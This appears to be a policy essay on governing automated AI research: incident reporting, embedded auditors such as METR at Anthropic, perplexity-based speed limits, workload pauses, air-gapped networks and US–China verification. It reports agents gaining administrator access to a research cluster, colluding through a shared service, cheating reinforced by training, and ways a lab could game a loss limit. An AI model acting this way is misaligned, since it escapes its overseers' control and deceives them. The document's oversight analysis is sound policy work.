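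#### Incidents

A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI systems are behaving worse or that the lab is monitoring them more closely. A lab with no monitoring could truthfully report no incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a good example. The company disclosed three incidents in July, but its scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. The published count might have stayed at three without that work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

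### Figures without limits

Even with accurate reports, officials would not know when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish many such figures, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits.

The labs' safety policies contain thresholds for automated research, but in much more general terms. The version of Anthropic's policy that Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe sets one at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. An official who learns that AI does 60% of a lab's research tasks can't tell from that figure whether the lab has crossed either threshold.

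Many of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so any warning may come too late. The metrics are more informative in combination. For example, it is more worrying if AI's role in important decisions and the number of defects found in its work both grow than if only one does.

### What the law already requires

Chan and colleagues write that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside labs or don't specify which indicators to report. They cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which compares the main laws as of January 2026.

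California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions covering models that a lab uses only internally. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and send officials a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". Both laws require a public report on a new model only when the lab makes it available to others.

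The EU AI Act probably applies to internal models too, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. The boundaries are untested, and a US lab that used a model only in its American offices might argue that the act doesn't apply.

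| Law | Does it reach internal models? | What officials receive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | A definition of extensive use, a register of developers, independent checks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, if the lab develops or runs the model at least partly in New York | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | A definition of extensive use, protection for whistleblowers, independent checks |
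| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the lab uses the model in the EU | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that the lab has not placed on the market |

The last entry is not entirely clear. Kwon and Casper also read the EU act as treating most working internal models as if they were on the market, because labs build them into larger systems. If that reading is right, a lab would arguably owe detailed reports on those models too.

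Illinois has gone further on independent checks with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. If they test whether a lab follows its own safety framework, they will cover internal models only to the extent that the framework does. Chan and colleagues don't discuss this law.

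So their claim is right about the indicators. The California, New York and EU rules require risk assessments and incident reports, but none requires labs to report the share of research that AI does or how they divide their spending. California and New York explicitly cover internal use, but officials there learn little because they receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them.

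Labs also write their own frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Fixed deadlines could also become a problem. If progress were ten times as fast as today, each quarterly summary would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a lab that took 15 days to report an incident would have made five months' worth in the meantime. The EU code partly avoids this by requiring a new assessment when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the lab decides what counts as material. Many small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a review.

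Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead start when a system does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A limit on the total compute a lab uses to run a model internally would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

### What an embedded auditor would do

An embedded auditor is an outside inspector who works in a lab with continuing access to its systems and records. The auditor could check the lab's reported figures against its logs and ask to see transcripts the lab hadn't thought to search.

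In the GovAI summary, Chan and colleagues call for "supervising frontier AI companies through embedded auditors", but the paper leaves most of the design open. The auditors could be accredited private firms or government bodies, and they could either check the lab's claims or supervise its research as it happens. Chan and colleagues don't say which records auditors could demand, who would receive their findings or what would happen if the findings were bad.

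To check a lab's figures, auditors need access to raw logs and the right to interview staff privately. The public may never hear of a problem if auditors report only to the lab's management. A government agency that receives their reports still needs legal powers to act on them. Auditors could be useful without the power to stop research themselves, as long as someone with that power reads their reports.

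Anthropic has started a voluntary version. In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on the other labs to do the same. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company computers and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. It could remove confidential information from the assessment METR published in November, but METR was free to disclose any removals.

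Keeping auditors inside the labs suits automated research better than testing before each release, because the research continues between releases. METR (2026) similarly considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public launch.

### The nuclear inspectors

Chan and colleagues name two existing models for this kind of oversight: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

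The NRC has normally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, who work there full-time but report to the agency. They walk through the plant, read control-room logs and watch tests and repairs. Specialists visit for more detailed inspections. Under section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, the operator must give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. The NRC usually moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

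| | NRC resident inspectors | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Government agency | Independent nonprofit |
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | Agreement with the company |
| Who receives the findings | The NRC, which publishes most inspection reports | Anthropic and, with confidential details removed, the public |
| What can follow from a bad finding | The NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down | METR can publish its conclusions |

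An internal AI model is like a reactor in one important way, because it can do harm before the lab sells access to it, just as a running reactor can be dangerous whether or not anyone outside uses its electricity. In both cases, someone who sees the daily work may notice a problem that would never appear in an incident report.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker on what the inspector checks. A nuclear plant has an approved design and written limits on measures such as temperature and pressure, so an inspector can compare a reading with a number. AI research has no such agreed limits. A reactor also changes slowly, while a lab may alter its internal models every day, and its work is spread over data centres that no inspector can walk through. The NRC can withhold or suspend a reactor's licence, but US labs don't need a licence to train a model.

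Bank supervision is a closer comparison in some respects, because bank examiners work mostly with records and have to judge whether managers understand risks in a business that keeps changing. But banks have capital requirements and standard accounts, which give examiners more to measure than an AI auditor would have today.

### METR's review as a trial

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives an early idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, including an internal-only model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and safeguards would probably limit the harm.

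In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that METR staff were about to receive. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

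Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

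The reason they agreed matters for the September paper. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough harm, rapid progress would remove that protection first, and METR would have to rely on safeguards and detection methods it already considered inadequate.

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw less of the evidence because Anthropic redacted some of it. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

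Nothing in the October review was withheld from readers, but it relied on a document the company had written. The November assessment used internal data that readers can't check. A government agency with a legal right to the full evidence could avoid this trade-off. Voluntary access has still been useful because it showed that monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

### Objections to inspection

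#### Trade secrets and security

Publishing how a lab uses compute could reveal its strategy, and publishing how it automates research could help competitors automate theirs. The second risk also affects safety, because it could speed up the automation that officials want to monitor. Anthropic gave that risk as the reason for its redactions in November.

Confidential reports to government would address much of this objection. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already share sensitive information with regulators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest publishing only industry-wide totals, but with so few frontier labs this may not hide much. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

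Auditors also add a risk of theft, since a spy could target them instead of the lab's staff. Having auditors work on the lab's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, limits the number of copies of sensitive information. A government database covering every lab would be a more attractive target, so officials should collect only what they need.

#### Inspectors who grow too close to the lab

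*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The point about authority is hard to answer because a company that can end an inspection can punish an inspector for an unwelcome finding. METR's staff were willing to criticize Anthropic's risk report in public, but that doesn't show what would happen if they found something that threatened Anthropic's business.

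Government inspectors can be swayed by pressure even though they have legal authority. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage grew. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant delay a safety shutdown largely to limit the cost to its owner.

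Rotating inspectors, setting rules on conflicts of interest and having a separate body review the inspectors would help, but all three require staff. Few experts would qualify as AI auditors if they could have no friends or former colleagues at any lab.

#### Too few qualified people

Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. If METR's six embedded staff each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 years to read them all.

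AI auditors could check samples instead of reading everything, as nuclear inspectors do, and could choose the samples at random so that the lab couldn't prepare for them. They could also use AI to search the rest, but they would need tools from outside the lab and some checks by hand, because the lab's own models might have the same faults the auditors were looking for.

Recruiting auditors would remain difficult because the people who best understand a training run can usually earn far more at a lab than in government. The paper's proposal to fund outside measurement would help most if the funding began years before inspections became compulsory, so that auditors had time to learn the work.

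#### Costs for smaller developers

Some of the indicators would cost little to collect because labs already keep records of their staff numbers, compute use and research spending. Tracking researchers' time or checking past work for defects would cost more, and a full-time team of auditors could be a heavy burden for a small company.

Chan and colleagues would therefore reserve the strictest requirements for companies at the frontier or above some threshold of AI research ability, but they admit that the threshold is hard to choose. A threshold set at today's frontier would soon apply to many small developers. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a university could download a model above the threshold within half a year. A rule that covered only the current leaders would exempt the university, but it would also exempt a large lab a few months behind them.

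New York's law instead uses a revenue threshold. From January 2027, it will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*. This exempts small companies, but it could miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing and uses all its chips for automated research.

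## Ways to slow, limit or halt automated AI research

Reports and inspections show officials what a lab is doing but don't slow it down, so Chan and colleagues also ask governments to develop ways to "pace and constrain" automated research before anyone knows whether they will be needed. They give each measure only a sentence or two, and much of the detail comes from proposals that lab leaders and their critics published in late 2026.

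### Conditions for continuing

One option is to let a lab keep developing or using a system only while it meets certain requirements. Chan and colleagues mention robust monitoring of automated research and wider consultation as examples. A regulator could enforce such a rule much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the terms of a reactor licence, but Congress would first have to create that power.

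In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and broader measures to pace the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Labs would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

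It is difficult to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. METR's October review of Anthropic found that the risk was probably low but that the company's evidence was inadequate. A regulator could have used that finding either to allow the next model or to block it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the blocking power but thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He sees more promise in capping the compute that labs may use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap more easily than a judgement about risk, though labs and regulators would still argue about which work counts as research.

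### Pausing part of a data centre

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, labs and data centre operators agree on procedures for incidents, including options to "pause specific AI R&D workloads". A workload is a set of programs running on a group of chips, such as one training run or one team of agents. Pausing only the dangerous workloads would let hospitals and businesses that depend on the lab's models keep using them.

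A lab can pause a training run fairly easily, because it regularly saves copies of the model and can restart from the latest one. A false alarm would therefore only delay the run. Identifying which workload to pause is harder, because an operator such as Microsoft or Oracle can see how many chips a lab is using, but not necessarily what for, and agents doing research may look much like agents serving customers. Labs would have to label their workloads in advance, and someone would have to check the labels.

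The lab's own staff would normally act first. If they refused or were too slow, a government with the legal power could order the data-centre operator to act. This gives less protection at Google, because it owns both its lab and its data centres.

The Hugging Face incident shows two more ways a pause could fail. OpenAI took 68 days to discover the full extent of what its agents were doing, and nobody can pause activity they haven't noticed. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, so the off switch would need to be on a system agents can't reach. Even then, it wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere.

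### Isolated research environments

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other network. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring labs to run certain tests and automated research systems on such networks, to prevent theft and contain AI systems that try to escape. People would bring in the code and data the agents needed and check whatever left. An embedded auditor could inspect the equipment and try to find a way out of the network.

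Physical separation would prevent mistakes like Anthropic's, in which a wrong setting left Claude connected to the internet during a hacking test. It would not stop agents inside the network from cooperating, as OpenAI's did through a shared internal service. It would also slow research, since staff would have to approve every new software package. A lab that wants to sell a finished model eventually has to move it off the isolated network, and something could leak in any transfer. A person who approves 10,000 lines of agent-written code can't be sure that nothing is hidden in them.

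### What a speed limit would measure

A speed limit would restrict how much AI capabilities could rise in a given period. A regulator might let a lab's best model gain at most 10 points a year on some scale. The scale would have to track the abilities that matter, work for every lab and be hard to manipulate. Ideally, a lab could also use it to see that it was about to cross the limit. Ordinary tests give little warning, because the lab gets the final score only after it has built the model. They also stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly.

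On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote the September paper. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that labs should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

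#### Perplexity in three words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text it has never seen begins "The cat sat" and continues "on a sofa", with each word counting as one token. The model gives "on" a probability of 1/2, "a" 1/4 and "sofa" 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity on these three words is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

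A better model might give each of the three words a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would score 1. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

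OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the losses use natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

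Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a limit at 0.70 would have to be ready very soon.

Limiting perplexity has a clear advantage over limiting compute, the usual basis for rules about large models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that covered only larger runs would have missed them. A perplexity limit applies however little compute a model needed, so it also covers gains from the better algorithms that would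 drive a software intelligence explosion.

#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants.

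oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures. Higher scores on Anthropic's capability index are better.

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

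Kaplan's second objection is that labs can shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train it or how they format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a lab builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit.

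Milder versions would work too. If the first model in the cat example gave "sofa" a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise from 4 to 200, even if its other predictions stayed the same. Auditors could probably catch such a crude change by reading the training code or by retraining the model briefly to recover the missing ability. They would find it harder to judge a lab that had changed its training method for reasons that might be genuine.

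The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face incident supports this concern, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced the main model's habit of cheating. Anthropic is also concerned that labs could use the time to find better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

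Thomas Larsen and his co-authors call such unused progress an overhang. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year-long limit, a lab could use the whole gain on the day the limit ended, and anyone who stole the algorithms could use it sooner. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore prefer to limit research on algorithms too.

Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four from his post: labs are hard to compare, the number doesn't correspond to particular dangers, it misses later training, and nobody knows how low it can go. They think a shared test set would largely solve the problem of comparing labs. They still favour the limit as a starting standard that labs could improve, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki doesn't say who the third party would be.

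Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to what a speed limit is meant to control, but METR had great difficulty estimating it even with access to Anthropic's data. For now, a workable limit would probably need to use at least the loss, which a lab can check before the later training, and a capability score measured after it.

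### Making a new model wait

Amodei's speed limit avoids much of the measurement problem by restricting what a lab does with a new model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The lab could still use the model for other work, and its researchers could still use the previous one.

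The amount of work the lab loses depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the wait is 60 days. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the lab loses between five and six days of work at the new speed. If it would make research twice as fast, the lab loses 30 days. So the rule works as a good speed limit should, delaying research only a little when progress is gradual and much more when it is explosive.

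The wait also sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, in which a model helps build its successor. In the September paper's growth model, rounds can become arbitrarily short. With a 60-day wait, there could be at most about six a year. Each round could still bring a very large gain, so the wait doesn't limit total progress.

Regulators would have to decide what "significantly" means, because a lab could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait. They would also have to define what counts as improving a future model. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a security flaw in the training code might also make training faster. Embedded evaluators with access to usage records could check ordinary cases but would have to use their judgment in many others.

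Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it throughout an acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach extremely dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add up to at most 12 weeks.

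The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project calculates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

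The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff and agents kept looking for better methods, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they found. The lab loses mainly the help the new model would have given it during those six weeks. A six-week delay can therefore matter a good deal in a commercial race even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

However, Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to this work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If those repairs prevented the theft of a model, they could be worth far more than three days. But Anthropic hasn't shown how serious the issues were, and it decides for itself whether the work is good enough to resume training.

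### Minimum safeguards from a 2025 workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) presents a more modest list of measures, designed for labs to follow before any law required them. The list came from a two-day workshop in 2025 with 20 participants from universities, industry, government and civil society in several countries. Researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote the paper, so the list has support from both China and the West.

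The participants agreed on two thresholds. A lab reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the lab should

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its AI systems, even if agents do the work
- have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

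The second threshold concerns speed. A lab reaches it when AI agents could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills. They would also have to need less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, labs should

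- quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
- protect critical software against theft by well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

At least one lab may already have passed the first threshold. If losing half its staff would halve a lab's output, the lab passes the threshold once AI more than doubles what its researchers produce. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, so the company would be past the threshold unless that estimate was at least double the true figure.

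It is not clear that the safeguards are in place. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack, which is the kind of misuse the second recommendation is meant to catch. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as non-binding aids to communication. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that waits for a threshold before preparing them will be late.

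### What the United States and China have agreed

A lab or country that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments share information about incidents, agree on norms for reporting early warnings and negotiate agreements to pace AI progress.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far begun only to share information about AI incidents. After a summit, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The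 AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this promise. None of these announcements limits research inside labs.

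The incident channel could still be useful. If agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and a lab may not know what its own agents are doing. Neither side can force the other to report, and each has a reason to stay silent about an incident that reveals a secret capability.

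### Checking compliance

An agreement to slow down would need a to include a way to detect cheating. Hardware is the most visible thing to monitor, because a large AI data centre needs a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues cite *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers verification through security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and information from staff. Much of this technology still needs development and testing.

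| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are and roughly how many chips they could run | What the chips are doing, and small or hidden sites |
| Chip registers and site visits | Who has the chips | Smuggled chips |
| Security features in chips or devices attached to them | How heavily the chips are in use and how much data they exchange | Chips without the equipment, or with equipment that someone has altered |
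| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether a training run matches the lab's records | Work that the lab never declared |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating samples of it. For example, a lab could save a copy of its model at 100 points during training. Inspectors would choose some of the stretches between copies at random, rerun them on computers they trust and check that the results match the lab's copies. If the lab had falsified 10 of the 100 stretches, inspectors who repeated 20 would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. They could work inside a sealed facility to keep the lab's methods secret.

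These methods suit big training runs better than automated research. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that many AI rules assume that progress comes from ever larger training runs, while labs are getting more of their gains by letting models reason for longer. A software intelligence explosion would make this problem worse because it would consist largely of agents writing code and running experiments on chips that could just as well be serving customers, so counting chips would not reveal it.

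An agreement would be easiest to check if it limited something physical, such as the total number of chips at each site. That limit would also restrict medical research and ordinary business. A rule aimed only at automated AI research would disrupt other work less, but inspectors would need to see what runs on the chips, information that governments and companies guard closely.

### The case against slowing down

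Chan and colleagues tell governments to weigh the danger of an explosion against delayed progress and abuse of the new powers. Amodei adds the danger of losing to authoritarian states. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", even though he wants AI development to slow down.

Slowing AI research could delay large benefits. If it delayed a cure by a year, people would die who could have lived. How much a society loses depends on which activity it restricts. During Amodei's waiting period, hospitals and drug companies could use the new model as soon as the lab released it, because the rule covers only its use in improving other models. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases through tax incentives, prizes, access to compute or promises to buy the results. None of this would fully replace the benefits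 of a faster pace, though those benefits would also be lost if that pace ended in disaster.

The objection about rivals is strongest against a long slowdown by one country. If a waiting period shortened US labs' average lead over China from seven months to five, a tenfold speed-up would then turn that lead into 50 months of progress instead of 70, which is still very large. But if the lead were only four months at the start, the same two-month delay would halve it.

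Amodei would protect the American lead over China with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks protecting the lead would provide far too little time. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead, so he thinks the United States should pause now and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, US labs would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

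Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. If one extra year of work is enough, the United States could plausibly manage it alone. If it takes ten years, only an international agreement would provide the time, and the verification methods it would depend on are not ready. A pause would give both countries a reason to develop those methods, but it would also use up the American lead if the talks failed.

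The third objection is that a government could use the power to stop research to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Fixed thresholds for every lab, published reasons and a right of appeal would help too, but each makes it harder to act quickly, and a court can't easily review a decision based on secret evidence. Lifland accepts that the power would have huge problems but still prefers it to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The danger of abuse is a better argument for narrow powers than for having none. A narrow power might be a temporary pause on one workload that lapses unless a court renews it.

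## Lab researchers among the authors

The proposed rules would bind the employers of several authors. Chan and colleagues list an affiliation for each of the 22 authors. The table sorts them by their work and adds company job titles from Olson and other press reports.

| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| People with a post at an AI company | Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist, OpenAI); Jack Clark (co-founder, Anthropic); Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer, Microsoft); Anton Korinek (economist, University of Virginia and Anthropic); Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley, and reportedly Meta) |
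| Pioneers of the field | Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto, Vector Institute); Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Université de Montréal, LawZero); Andrew Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst) |
| Other computer scientists | Thore Graepel (University College London); Philip Torr (Oxford); Sheila McIlraith (Toronto, Vector Institute); Jeff Clune (University of British Columbia, Vector Institute); Sören Mindermann (CASP) |
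| Law, philosophy, economics and AI policy | Christoph Winter (CASP, Institute for Law & AI); Hilary Greaves (Oxford); Alan Chan (GovAI); Sam Manning (GovAI, Foundation for American Innovation); Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation); Ben Bariach (Oxford); Girish Sastry (Guidelight); Tom Davidson (Forethought); Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute) |

The paper lists only Berkeley as Song's affiliation. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, cites the Wall Street Journal in saying that Song is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. Song could hold both posts, since professors often work for companies too. Song also left a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of frontier AI companies.

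No author lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, xAI or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Google DeepMind's absence is the most notable, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Google's researchers disagree with the paper, since 191 Google employees signed the July letter.

### What writing in a personal capacity means

Stan reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, which means each vouches for the text under their own name. With 22 authors and a long list of options, each probably accepts the general argument without supporting every measure.

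The researchers' participation doesn't commit their employers to anything. OpenAI doesn't have to admit auditors just because Pachocki thinks governments should consider them, and Anthropic would be free to lobby against a limit on capabilities that Clark has endorsed. The phrase also leaves open whether a company read and approved the text before publication.

Readers easily mistake the call for the position of the lab researchers' employers. 凤凰网's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, describes executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft jointly urging policymakers to act.

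In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI, and said that neither company was "acting responsibly" (City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. TheWrap quotes him as writing "I personally think" in one sentence and "we do not yet have a plan" in the next, which leaves it unclear whether "we" means Anthropic. Anthropic did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

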